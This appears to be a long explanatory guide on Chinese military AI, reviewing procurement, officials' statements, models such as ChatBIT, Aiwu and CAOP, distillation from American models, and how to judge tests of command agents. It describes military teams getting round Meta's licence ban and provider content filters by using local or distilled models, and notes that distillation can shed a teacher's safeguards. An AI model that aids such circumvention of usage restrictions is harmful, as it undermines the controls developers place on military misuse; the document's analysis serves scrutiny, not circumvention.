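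The evidence on space is less clear. The researchers found few requests to apply AI to general awareness of objects in orbit, and those mostly concerned collecting data, predicting orbits and forecasting space weather. They found a number of others under space targeting, but these were short, and it was hard to tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The Chinese word 目标 is also ambiguous because it can mean a target for a weapon or an object for a sensor to detect.

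Most of the tenders had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. The 2,090 award notices that stated a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. McFaul and colleagues report that awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They call this a 16% increase, but the figures give 20%.

Probasco and colleagues infer from the budgets and deadlines that the PLA is trying out many ideas and expects some to fail. This is probably right for the software projects. But their collection also includes items such as cameras and access gates, for which short deadlines are normal. Many tenders also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which doesn't fit well with a search for the newest ideas.

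### What leaders and officers have said in 2026

*国防支出首提“智能化”* (Guo, 2026), a *Global Times* article, reports that in March 2026 a military spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, listed intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending for the first time. A Chinese military expert told the newspaper that mechanization was basically complete but intelligentization had only just begun.

Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually establishing an "intelligent military system" at a 30 July study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body. News outlets described this as a call for wider use of AI, which is a fair paraphrase because "intelligent" here translates 智能化, the PLA's word for intelligentization. But Xinhua's Chinese account does not use the usual term for AI, 人工智能, or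 mention language models, agents or automated command. The English and Chinese accounts are both summaries, so Xi may have said more.

The Chinese account is also worth reading for a paragraph, missing from the English one, in which Xi asks ministries and local governments to support defence work and calls for a stronger "integrated national strategic system". McFaul and colleagues connect that phrase with the aims of military-civil fusion. In both accounts, Xi also asks for realistic testing and evaluation when he discusses combat capability.

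*Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian report apparently based on one by Bloomberg, summarises two articles on AI and command that the journal *China Military Science* published in August. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the Army Engineering University, wrote that the PLA should gather huge amounts of combat data and display the situation in real time. He wanted algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions as events unfold. In the other, scholars from his university and NUDT proposed strengthening joint decision-making by people and machines, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up plans.

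The difference between "automate decisions" and "help commanders" matters, but it may be lost in translation from Chinese through English into Ukrainian. Anyone who wants to quote Zhu on automation needs to check the journal itself. The articles are good evidence that senior people at two PLA universities favour AI in command, but much weaker evidence of an agreed policy.

*PLA Daily* has published both enthusiastic and cautious articles on intelligent command. In July, *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升* argued that more complex and fiercely contested battlefields call for intelligent command and control. In November, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* accepted that the technology had improved speed, precision and how much commanders can see, but warned that uncertainty remained in every link of the chain of command, though less visibly. The newspaper has also long insisted that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026) examines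 this claim in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

### Why the PLA wants these systems

Speed is the reason best supported by Chinese documents. Zhu argues for it, as do Huang and colleagues, who write that commanders have less and less time to decide and that human planning alone is no longer enough.

The argument that the PLA wants decision-support software to compensate for weak officers relies more on inference. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so few serving officers have commanded in combat, and its leaders have complained for years about commanders' judgement. Foreign analysts infer the link between those complaints and the purchase of software. Probasco and colleagues write in their summary that the PLA "views" decision support as a way to compensate for its officers, but in their conclusions they write only that it "may be particularly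 interested" in such a use. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

Researchers at the National Defense University had a more practical problem. Large simulations need senior commanders to react to unexpected events, but CASAWI's *World’s First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, which appears to repeat Chen's story, reports that these commanders are limited in number and availability. A virtual commander can be useful in such simulations even if nobody distrusts human commanders.

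Liu's study shows that Chinese defence researchers look to American systems for lessons. Probasco and colleagues go further, claiming that the PLA is buying AI to offset American strengths. They base this on the many requests for undersea detection and on what they already know about Chinese worries over American submarines, but none of the tenders they quote on the subject mentions those submarines. Kania argues more broadly that the PLA sees AI in command as a chance to challenge the dominance of the United States and NATO. In *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) instead emphasise integration, which is also a theme of Xi's July remarks.

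The most speculative motive is political. Nouwens raises the possibility in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that AI-enabled command could help the leadership overcome disloyalty among officers. Xi did speak about loyalty in July, but the Chinese account discusses loyalty and unmanned technology in separate paragraphs and doesn't connect them.

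## How to check what a system was built from

The military systems described below are all adaptations of a base model that someone else had released. Readers can usually find the builders' main choices in the method section, and knowing the Chinese terms makes the search quicker.

| Choice | Term to search for | What it gains | What it can break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 基座模型 | Fluent language without the cost of training | The system inherits the base model's gaps and licence |
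| Specialised data | 专用语料 | Military vocabulary and formats | Poor data teaches errors, and outsiders cannot check secret data |
| Fine-tuning | 微调 | Better results on the task in the training examples | Other abilities may get worse, and the knowledge goes out of date |
| Retrieval | 知识库 | Current facts from documents a person can open | A wrong or missing document leads to a wrong answer |
| Distillation | 蒸馏 | Some of a large model's skill in a small one | The student copies errors and may lose the teacher's safeguards |
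| Small size | 本地部署 (local deployment) | The model runs on a closed network or a ship | Weaker memory and language |

Specialised data is the scarcest ingredient. Tao, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-KE* that very little military text is labelled for training because it is sensitive, and that new equipment and tactics soon make the labels out of date. To extract facts from military documents, their team, mostly at the National University of Defense Technology, relied on prompting, which means giving the model instructions and a few examples at the time of use without changing its weights. They report results comparable to those of trained models. But their equations contain "learnable parameters", which require training, so a reader should find out what the team trained and on what data.

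Fine-tuning can change every weight in the base model, or it can leave those weights alone and train small sets of extra numbers added to the model's layers. The second method, LoRA, takes less computing. Zhu, Gao and colleagues tried both for Wuxin, a system that answers questions about military training injuries, and got more accurate answers by changing every weight. That result covers only one narrow subject, and LoRA tends to disturb the base model less. The C2-LLM paper's references include a study whose title, "LoRA learns less and forgets less", summarises this trade-off.

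### ChatBIT (2024)

Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences built ChatBIT by fine-tuning Llama-13B, a 13-billion-weight base model from the American company Meta. ChatBIT is the question-answering model that news outlets compared with GPT-4. Cheung (2024) gives the fullest English account in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*.

ChatBIT's base model appears to be the first Llama, although Cheung places it in the Llama 2 family. Cheung's article links to Meta's paper of February 2023 and gives a training set of one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama 2 came out that July and was trained on two trillion. It also lists the first Llama's training data, which was English except for a little computer code and Wikipedia text in 20 languages (4.5% of the data), all written in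 Latin or Cyrillic script. ChatBIT's fine-tuning therefore probably had to supply most of its Chinese as well as its military knowledge.

Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper as an example of LoRA fine-tuning. Cheung's article is less reliable on training data. It says Chinese researchers have adapted Llama using materials that include military dialogue records and classified documents, but the note for that sentence cites a paper on policing. The sentence is therefore not evidence that ChatBIT was trained on classified documents.

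The tests compare ChatBIT with only one other model, Vicuna-13B, which is also a fine-tuned Llama-13B. The comparison is fairer than it first looks because the two models differ mainly in their fine-tuning. In one example, ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly and Vicuna did not. In another, Vicuna gave a superficial answer about how to measure a weapon's contribution to combat power. Unsurprisingly, military training examples helped with military questions. The tests don't show whether a better base model would have done just as well if it could search the same documents.

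Meta's licence forbids military use. Cheung concludes that the ban did not work, and it's hard to see how it could have, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can adapt them in private.

### Aiwu and C2-LLM

Cui and colleagues, at the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police, are unusually open about what Aiwu contains. They built it on GLM-6B, a Chinese model with six billion weights, and had moved to its successor, GLM3-6B, by the time of publication. They connected the model to a talking "virtual staff officer", a set of smaller models for particular tasks, and a store of documents.

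Cui and colleagues use the word "training" (训练) even for putting instructions, context and examples into the prompt, which they call "prompt engineering training". The system gets its military facts through retrieval. Its architecture has a place for fine-tuning, but they list further training of the base model as future work, so the version they tested probably ran on GLM's original weights.

Cui and colleagues describe one test, in which a commander responding to an earthquake asks aloud for the nearest rescue forces, a route and a march plan. The language model picks out the task, people and place, and a person confirms them. The software then calls smaller models that find the forces and plan the route, and the system writes up the results. Cui and colleagues describe this output but do not score it. They judge that performance was broadly as expected, and admit that they had little data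 for the scenario and that its quality was not high.

In this design the language model is mostly an interface to other software. That is sensible, because a route planner plans routes better than a small language model does, but it makes a good march plan weak evidence of the language model's own ability. Cheung's 2024 article describes Aiwu as able to "execute diverse mission tasks under challenging conditions", but the Aiwu paper reports a single relief task, using public and sanitised data, and treats the control of crewed and uncrewed vehicles as an extension.

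Three of Aiwu's authors also worked on C2-LLM. Qiu and colleagues designed it to turn reports into event records, build knowledge graphs (networks of facts about how units, places and equipment are connected), draft plans, and extract positions for map software. The abstract in *Systems Engineering and Electronics* presents a method for building a specialised model but doesn't name the base model. The reference list includes GLM, Qwen, Baichuan 2 and LoRA. These are clues to what C2-LLM was built from, though authors also cite models they rejected.

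Qiu and colleagues compare C2-LLM with older methods in words instead of scores. They say it may state false facts, needs a lot of computing power, and produces plans of limited practicality. For knowledge graphs, they describe the older method as highly accurate and low in cost, although experts have to write its rules by hand.

They also print a sample answer to the question of how many steps there are in reaching a command decision. The model gives five, but the last is carrying out the decision, which comes after reaching it. The answer sounds like doctrine and cites no source, so an officer would need to know the subject already to notice the problem.

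### Running a model locally or remotely

Builders can run a model on their own computers or send questions over the internet to a larger one. Cui and colleagues imitated a closed military network by running Llama-7B and the two small GLM models on two graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. They also tried GLM-3, GLM-4 and Baidu's Ernie 3.5 online.

They rate the six models much the same. They call all six "usable" for picking out names and places and rate the plans from all six as worth consulting, though they note Llama's weak Chinese. GLM-4, which they list at 130 billion weights, was the only one that could search the web and the only one they rated well for explaining its results. GLM-4 would have won on those ratings alone, but they chose GLM-6B because it was Chinese, cheap to run and able to work offline.

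The online models also gave different answers from one attempt to the next, and direct military questions triggered the providers' content filters. A local model's answers vary too, unless its operator turns down the random sampling. But a remote provider can update or withdraw a model at any time, while a local model stays the same until its owner changes it, so testers can go back to the exact version they examined.

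Running locally means using a weaker model. Cui and colleagues write that GLM-6B has limited memory and language ability, and that leading instructions easily mislead it. This is a problem in a staff assistant, because a commander who already favours a plan is likely to ask leading questions.

Builders can also shrink a model through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. In its four-bit form, GLM-6B needs only seven gigabytes of memory to begin fine-tuning. Cheung's 2024 article reports that quantization saves memory without much loss of performance. If a team plans to use the compressed version, a reader should still check that the team tested that version.

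### A worked example: CAOP (2026)

*A method for constructing a domain-specific large language model* (Ouyang, Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines nearly all these choices. The system, CAOP (short for "carrier air-hub operation parsing"), turns mission logs, command messages and support reports from an aircraft carrier into structured records. It doesn't schedule or direct aircraft, but Ouyang and colleagues hope other software will use the records to draw up schedules and find conflicts in them.

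They considered large cloud models too demanding for a ship and local models too weak at the task, so they used one to train the other. The teacher was a cloud model that the abstract doesn't name. It produced examples of six kinds of information:

- entities, such as aircraft and equipment
- relations between entities
- statistics
- predictions
- the joint meaning of text and numbers
- signs of abnormal events

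The student was Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained it with a "parameter-efficient" method, a family that includes LoRA. The model's weights alone need about 64 gigabytes, which would fill both cards in the Aiwu tests. "Locally deployable" here therefore means that the model can run on a good server, but not on a laptop.

The full paper should show what data the team gave the teacher model. If they sent real carrier logs to a cloud service, they gave up some of the secrecy that a local model is meant to protect. If they sent invented or public logs, the student model may have been trained on tidier data than real carrier logs.

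When CAOP is in use, its software looks up relevant entries in a knowledge base of carrier operations and finds similar past cases. It then checks the model's draft for agreement with that evidence and for a consistent structure, and corrects the fields that fail. This can catch an invented aircraft or a missing time. It is less likely to catch an error already in the log or the knowledge base, because the record and the evidence would agree. *Key technologies and prospects of large models for decision support*, a review of AI for carrier flight decks, proposes more independent checks, including rule engines, collision detection and simulation, before anyone confirms a plan.

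The average score rose from 13.3 for Qwen3-32B to 18.4 with CAOP, a gain of 5.1 points or 38.3%. Neither the Chinese nor the English abstract gives the maximum score, and the result means little without it. These three maximums are only illustrations:

| If the maximum were | Before | After | Share of missing points recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 67% | 92% | 76% |
| 30 | 44% | 61% | 31% |
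| 100 | 13% | 18% | 6% |

The gain is 38.3% in every row, but the first system would be nearly perfect and the last nearly useless. Anyone who quotes the percentage should first find the scoring rules in the full paper.

The comparison with people is also unclear, and its wording has changed. The English abstract of the first online version, *A Method for Constructing a Domain-Specific Large Language Model*, described CAOP's performance as "comparable to human experts". The later English abstract says it "approaches expert-level evaluation". The later Chinese abstract keeps the stronger verb, 媲美 ("rivals"), but adds that the results hold under the paper's experimental settings.

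None of these versions explains how the team made the comparison. It would be good evidence if experts processed the same logs and graders didn't know which records came from people. It would be much weaker if experts only looked at CAOP's output and approved of it. The number of experts and the time they had also matter.

Ouyang and colleagues also report that CAOP beat the cloud models they compared it with. Readers should check whether those models had the same knowledge base. If they did not, only CAOP could look things up during the test. The best evidence of what each part of the system contributes would be an ablation, which repeats the test with one part removed at a time. Without one, readers can't rule out that most of the 5.1 points came from retrieval and very few from distillation.

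### The 2026 reviews of distillation

CAOP doesn't name its teacher model, which raises the question of how often Chinese military researchers train their models on the output of American ones. That question became news in July 2026. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report, drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers for the Jamestown Foundation and shared the research with Reuters, which checked the literature and added about two dozen cases. The two reviews therefore overlap heavily, so adding their totals would count many papers twice, and their findings aren't independent.

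The 80 cases the reviewers found include a National University of Defense Technology paper on shrinking an image-processing model for drones and a target-recognition model from the Academy of Military Sciences, so not all of them are copies of American language models. Cheung also finds that most of the work on public security seems to use Chinese models as teachers.

Some papers name the American model they used to produce training data. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a People's Armed Police laboratory, collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. Their paper appeared in the same journal issue as the Aiwu paper, and the two share an author. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training text for a model that classifies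 social media posts.

That last paper is cited in one of the three misplaced notes in Cheung's 2026 article. Going by the titles, reference 13 in the text corresponds to note 10, reference 9 to note 13, and reference 10 to note 9.

*Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (2025), by You Gang and colleagues, is a paper from PLA Unit 96941 published in *Command Control & Simulation* (note 7). The researchers had GPT-3.5 write short descriptions of computer code, then trained smaller models on them. They found no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision between GPT-3.5's summaries and those of the smaller models. This is a good result for a narrow task, though the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

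Cheung writes that the unit may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, because unit numbers beginning with 96 are assigned to that force. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing but gives no basis. Both could be right, since a missile force needs intelligence and network staff. Cheung's version is safer to repeat because readers can check the reasoning.

Reuters also reports that the researchers used GPT-3.5 "to process sensitive military source code" and that they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. These two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the team sent only harmless code to GPT-3.5 and trained a local model to handle the sensitive code. The description of the training data in You's paper should show whether it did.

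A Chinese base model may also have been trained on an American model's outputs, a practice called distillation, before any military team adapted it. Cheung cites tests by a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its maker. Cheung treats these answers as evidence of distillation. They are suggestive, but a model can also pick up such phrases from chatbot conversations posted online.

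### Replies to the reviews

Cheung and Reuters both accept that distillation is a standard technique. The dispute is about taking a company's outputs without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic told Reuters that it does not sell access to Claude in China. China rejects the American accusations, accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and argues that American firms do much the same. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

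In November, Reuters published a broader review of more than 300 documents, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It covers Chinese industry and universities as well as government. One team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. The team warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. According to a US official, Chinese regulators told their American counterparts in July that distillation was standard practice. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

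Another reply is that student models remain weaker than their teachers. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, argues this in *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), and describes distillation as "transferring selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system". The argument is fair for general ability but less reassuring for narrow tasks, where You's team found no significant difference and Ouyang's team reported beating cloud models using retrieval. A military buyer who needs only code summaries or deck records may not care that the student is worse at everything else.

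Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China overall. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Published papers can't settle this, because few teams train the same model with and without the teacher model's answers.

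## How to judge the tests of command agents

You's team could compare each code summary with the code it described. Tests of command agents seldom have anything so solid to check against, because nobody has an answer sheet for a battle. Researchers measure what they can observe instead, such as games won, minutes saved or marks from an expert. Five questions help a reader work out what they measured and how much it is worth:

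1. What task did the agent perform? Remembering a report, drafting a plan and winning a game take different abilities, and success at one is weak evidence of the others.
2. What did the researchers compare it with? Almost any agent looks good beside a weak rival. The fairest rival has the same information, time and base model.
3. How many trials did they run? Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so one good run could be luck.
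4. Who scored the results? The rules of a game can do it, or graders who don't know which plan came from the machine. Designers who mark their own system have a reason to be generous.
5. What happened when information was missing or false? Battlefield reports arrive late or garbled, and an enemy may have planted some of them.

### Games with a clear winner

The rules of a wargame determine which side did better, so nobody has to judge. *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation this way. A language model gives each team of pieces a broad task, then divides that task among the individual pieces. The teams communicate during the game, and the model draws lessons from games it has lost, so the agent can improve without training the model's weights.

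The researchers played the agent against three existing programs, DemoAgent, ZdzjAgent and Alphawar, taking each side of the same scenario in turn. They also tested a rival program, RDAgent, and two cut-down versions of their own agent in the same games.

| Version | Wins as red | Wins as blue | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RDAgent | 56.0% | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| New agent without team coordination | 64.0% | 84.7% | 74.4% |
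| New agent without memory | 68.0% | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| Full new agent | 71.3% | 90.7% | 81.0% |

Every version did better as blue, so the scenario seems to favour that side. Quoting only the blue results would make the agent look almost 10 points stronger than it was.

The choice of opponents matters too. DemoAgent is weak, winning only about 3% to 15% of its games on three other maps. Without the games against DemoAgent, the full agent's win rate would drop to 74.5% and RDAgent's would drop further, to 52.5%, so the full agent's lead doesn't depend on the easy opponent.

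The win rates for individual pairings are all even whole numbers, as they would be if each pairing played 50 games a side. That would make 300 games for each version. On this assumption, the 18-point lead over RDAgent is far too large to be luck. But the memory module added three points, or nine games in 300, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Team coordination added between six and seven points, which is borderline.

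Results for single pairings are even less certain. The agent won 60% of its games as red against ZdzjAgent. If that was 30 games out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, so the two programs might be evenly matched when the agent plays red. Wang and colleagues also ran the language model at a temperature of 0.95, which makes its choice of words fairly random. That is another reason to want many games.

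On the three other maps the agent won 76.0%, 79.3% and 80.0% of its games, while the best of its rivals on each map won about 60%, so its skill was evidently not limited to one map. The results can't show how it would do against people, because every opponent was software, although Wang and colleagues cite their institute's online platform for matches between people and machines. The first work in their reference list is an article by Qi Dawei and the wargame designer Hu Xiaofeng, and its title includes the question "How far is it from game-playing to operational command".

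### Designs without a published score

Other wargame papers give less evidence to judge. In *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame Decision-making Agents*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose joining a large language model to smaller, older kinds of decision software. These include behaviour trees, which work like branching checklists, and deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The combination makes sense because language models are more flexible than the smaller programs but slower. In the abstract, they promise "new ideas and technical pathways" but give no win rate. The paper is worth citing for its design, but not as evidence of how well any agent performs.

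*Dynamic Task Planning for Wargaming Based on Large Language Models* (Liu, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes another system, built around DeepSeek-V3, that makes a plan for the whole game and updates it during play. Before searching its memory, the model rewrites the query to fill in missing context. The abstract reports "good" task planning and instruction-following. "Good" means little without a comparison, so a reader should check whether the full paper compares the system with a rival or with a version that lacks the memory module.

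The *Defence Technology* article by Zhang and colleagues on Command-agent, the Tsinghua system, has the boldest title of the group. The word "reconstructing" describes an ambition, and only the article's experiments can show how much of it the team achieved. The university page that lists the article puts the figure 5.9 beside it. This is the journal's impact factor, which measures how often other researchers cite its articles, not how well the agent performs.

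### Scores that a person has to give

Staff work has no winner, so someone has to score it. *Coordination Framework for Collaborative Disposal of Multi-intelligent Agents* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a useful example because its score sheet is public. The paper, published less than three months after submission, describes a team of agents for responding to sudden incidents, using the case of a maritime patrol near an island. Seven of its eight authors work at the North Automatic Control Technology Institute in Taiyuan.

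Each agent's language model plans by exploring a tree of possible next steps and revising its choices when a step fails. Each agent acts as the duty chief, the staff officer or the support staff. The researchers fine-tuned Jiuge, a Chinese base model with around 70 billion weights, for each role, using material such as incident reports, proposals and reviews.

They compared the new system with MetaGPT, a general framework for teams of agents, on 12 tasks. A score of 0 means the agent failed, 1 that its work was basically workable, 2 that it was roughly as expected, and 3 that it succeeded completely. Each cell below gives MetaGPT's score, then the new system's.

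| Stage | Duty chief | Staff officer | Support staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasping the situation | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Deciding what to do | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Organising the response | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Reviewing afterwards | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The new system scored 16 out of a possible 36, twice MetaGPT's 8, and never got the top mark of 3 on any task. Wu and colleagues write that it did better than MetaGPT on every task, but by their own scores it won nine, tied two and lost one. The loss is worrying because the staff officer agent failed to grasp the situation, and a wrong picture at that stage would spoil the advice based on it.

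Wherever the two systems' scores differ, they differ by one point, so the whole result depends on how the scorers distinguished between adjacent ratings such as "basically workable" and "roughly as expected". Wu and colleagues don't name the scorers, or say how many times each agent attempted each task or which base model MetaGPT used. If MetaGPT ran on a model without the specialised fine-tuning, the gain may come mostly from the training examples rather than the new framework.

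### Why speed is easier to measure than judgement

The same paper's second set of results looks much more impressive. Wu and colleagues report that five staff tasks took 240 minutes in total by traditional methods and 16 minutes with their system. The time needed to grasp the situation fell from 30 minutes to two, and the time for the review afterwards fell from 80 minutes to four.

They describe this as a change from hours to minutes, although three of the five traditional times are under an hour. They based the traditional times on how duty staff officers work now, but don't explain how they measured them. All five are multiples of ten, so they may be estimates. The column headings refer to the time needed to complete "allocation", so the two columns may not cover the same work.

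The bigger problem is that nobody scored the quality of the work done in those 16 minutes. The staff officer agent's 0 was for grasping the situation, and that stage accounts for 28 minutes of the time saved in this second comparison. The two tests may have used different runs, but finishing a stage in two minutes doesn't show that the agent did it well.

Many abstracts report speed because it is easy to measure. Researchers don't have to agree on what a good plan is, and they can record the time saved on every run. Quality is harder to measure. A sound decision can turn out badly and a reckless one can succeed, so a single outcome is poor evidence. Experts can also disagree about the same plan. Serious mistakes may be rare, and a team needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 100 runs.

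Researchers can still measure quality, though it takes work. They can ask several experts to write their own plans, mix these with the agent's, and have other experts grade them all without knowing where each came from. They can then publish how often the graders agreed. They can also count definite mistakes, such as an order to a unit that doesn't exist or a schedule that needs the same vehicle in two places at once.

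Speed is the only measure in one reported comparison of DeepSeek with human commanders. Defensemirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025) reports that a team led by Professor Fu Yanfang at Xi'an Technological University used DeepSeek to generate 10,000 military scenarios in 48 seconds. The team said human commanders would need up to 48 hours.

Simple arithmetic makes both numbers doubtful. Writing 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would leave human planners about 17 seconds for each, which is too short to write a military scenario. Perhaps the 48 hours refers to a smaller job, or to people using other software. The model would have less than five thousandths of a second for each scenario. Even if a scenario ran to only 200 words, DeepSeek would have to write more than 40,000 words a second. A large cluster of computers might manage that, but it seems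 likelier that the model produced some templates and ordinary software varied the details. In that case, many of the 10,000 scenarios could be near copies of one another.

As Defensemirror reports it, the team's release doesn't cover whether the scenarios were realistic, different from each other or useful for training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test of software for the same kind of job, because they measured the accuracy of each scenario's elements as well as the software's speed. Their software matches data about a scenario to templates for its parts, generates the parts in parallel and uses a language model to join them. They report advantages over other methods in both accuracy and speed, but the abstract gives no figures and describes the test set only as "specific".

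The same emphasis on speed affects how soldiers are graded. For *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战*, an October report for *PLA Daily*, 张, 李 and 毛 (2026) visited the digital training centre of a Rocket Force brigade. Trainers there used to score exercises partly by impression. Software now analyses the training data and shows which crew reacted slowly and where coordination broke down. This is better than relying on impressions, but a crew that misreads a situation and reacts quickly could still score well on reaction time.

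### The battalion staff agent of March 2026

A paper from the National University of Defense Technology is the most useful case for practising the five questions. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) lists Bo Huang as the lead author, *Command Control & Simulation* as the journal and 12 March 2026 as the date. The agent combines language models with live battlefield data at battalion level. It picks out the most important information, points to what the commander doesn't yet know and assembles scattered reports into one account, as an experienced staff officer would. CW Pakistan also reports that the agent is already part of a command platform, but the test didn't examine that claim.

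The original paper is worth finding, because CW Pakistan's figures are second-hand and Pekingnology traced the Baidu story to a misreading of a paper in this journal. The author's name, "Bo Huang", could stand for several Chinese names, so it is better to start by searching the issues from March 2026 onwards for 国防科技大学 (the university) together with 营 (battalion) and 智能体 (agent).

The reported test was a simulated landing. Five military experts took part, with an average of 12 years' service and experience in amphibious warfare research. CW Pakistan reports that the command team completed its observe, orient, decide, act loop 43% faster, and that the agent recalled vital data with over 90% accuracy under electronic jamming.

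The headline says the system outperforms human commanders by 43%, but the article says it let the command team act 43% faster "than before". As worded, the article's figure compares people with the agent to people without it, so it doesn't show whether the agent could beat a commander. The article also says the researchers "pitted" the agent against the experts, which sounds like a contest. The experts may have been its users, rivals or judges, and the paper's method section should show which.

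"43% faster" is also ambiguous. If a team used to need 100 minutes for a decision, it now needs 57 if the time fell by 43%, but about 70 if the number of decisions per hour rose by 43%. A reader should also check when timing started and stopped. An agent that shortens the reading of reports would speed up the observing and orienting steps, but it might leave the commander just as long to decide, which could be a good thing. The figure also doesn't show whether the quality of the decisions changed.

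The order of the trials matters too. If the experts worked through the landing without the agent and then repeated it with the agent, practice alone would have made them quicker the second time. In a fair test, some experts start with the agent and others without it, and each attempt uses a different scenario.

A reader checking the 90% figure can look for the word 召回率 ("recall"), which in machine learning means the share of relevant items that a system finds. If 100 facts matter and the system returns 91 of them, its recall is 91%, even if it also returns 300 irrelevant ones. Precision (精确率) is the share of returned items that are relevant, and a commander short of time needs both measures to be high. CW Pakistan's phrase about accuracy might be a journalist's paraphrase of recall, or the researchers may have measured something else.

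The effect of the jamming is just as important. If it only blocked new messages, the agent just had to retrieve what it had received earlier, which any database can do. A result over 90% would be a real achievement if the jamming damaged the messages and the agent had to work out what they meant. CW Pakistan adds that human commanders could not match this performance, which is unsurprising because computers store information more reliably than people remember it. A comparison with staff officers using an ordinary searchable message log would have been more useful.

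A test with five experts can give some evidence that an agent saves time. If the agent made no difference, the chance that all five would be faster with it is one in 32, or about 3%. So if all five were faster, and practice doesn't explain it, the agent probably saves time for people like them. But five people give only a rough idea of how much time it saves, and very little evidence about safety. If each expert used the agent once and none met a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeating the trials with the same five would give more chances to catch errors, but it would not show how other officers would use the agent.

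Their background also matters, because officers who study amphibious warfare know what a good answer looks like but may be better than an ordinary battalion staff at noticing when the agent is wrong. An average can also hide large differences between people. Five people with 12 years each have the same average as one with 30 years and four with seven and a half.

Western trials have this problem too. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a two-week American exercise in which 61 students played the staff of an army division and worked with an AI agent that had the same doctrine and operational documents as they did. The article concludes that AI can be a "powerful cognitive partner" if it has proper resources. The students formed one staff in one exercise, so the sample size is closer to one than to 61 for judging whether staffs make better decisions with an agent. However, 61 people can report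 many more experiences and problems than five.

### Missing reports and false ones

An agent that copes well with jamming may do badly with deception, because jamming mostly removes information while deception adds false information. An agent with an excellent memory will retain false reports as well as it retains true ones.

A test of voice control can include difficult conditions and still use only genuine orders. Chinese engineers have combined noise filtering, a list of tactical vocabulary and a fine-tuned language model to turn spoken orders into commands, and report that this works better than baseline methods in battlefield noise. Such a result shows that the system understood the speaker, but not what it would do with a mistaken order or one from an unauthorised speaker.

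Wu and colleagues tested a different kind of gap. In their task-allocation experiment, enemy interference stops the duty posts from communicating, and each post chooses its own task without a central controller. Yet each post still has accurate information about where the other posts and all the tasks are, and what each task needs. This is much easier than the situation the agents' designers describe when they set out the framework, in which duty staff struggle to get consistent information from many different kinds of source.

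*Intelligence Enhancement and Intelligence Limitations for Class ChatGPT-Like Empowered Command and Control*, a study by Chinese intelligence scholars, follows information through the command process. It finds that tools like ChatGPT could greatly improve that process, but warns that the tools' limited intelligence could have catastrophic consequences. The argument rests on a model of information flow rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how often such failures would happen.

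Researchers could test directly how an agent handles missing or contradictory reports by giving it the same scenario three times: once with complete reports, once with an important report missing and once with a report that contradicts the others. They would then record whether the agent pointed out the problem, asked for more information or carried on as if nothing were wrong. The main concern is an agent that carries on confidently, which a test that scores only the finished plan could miss.

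### How a simulator can flatter an agent

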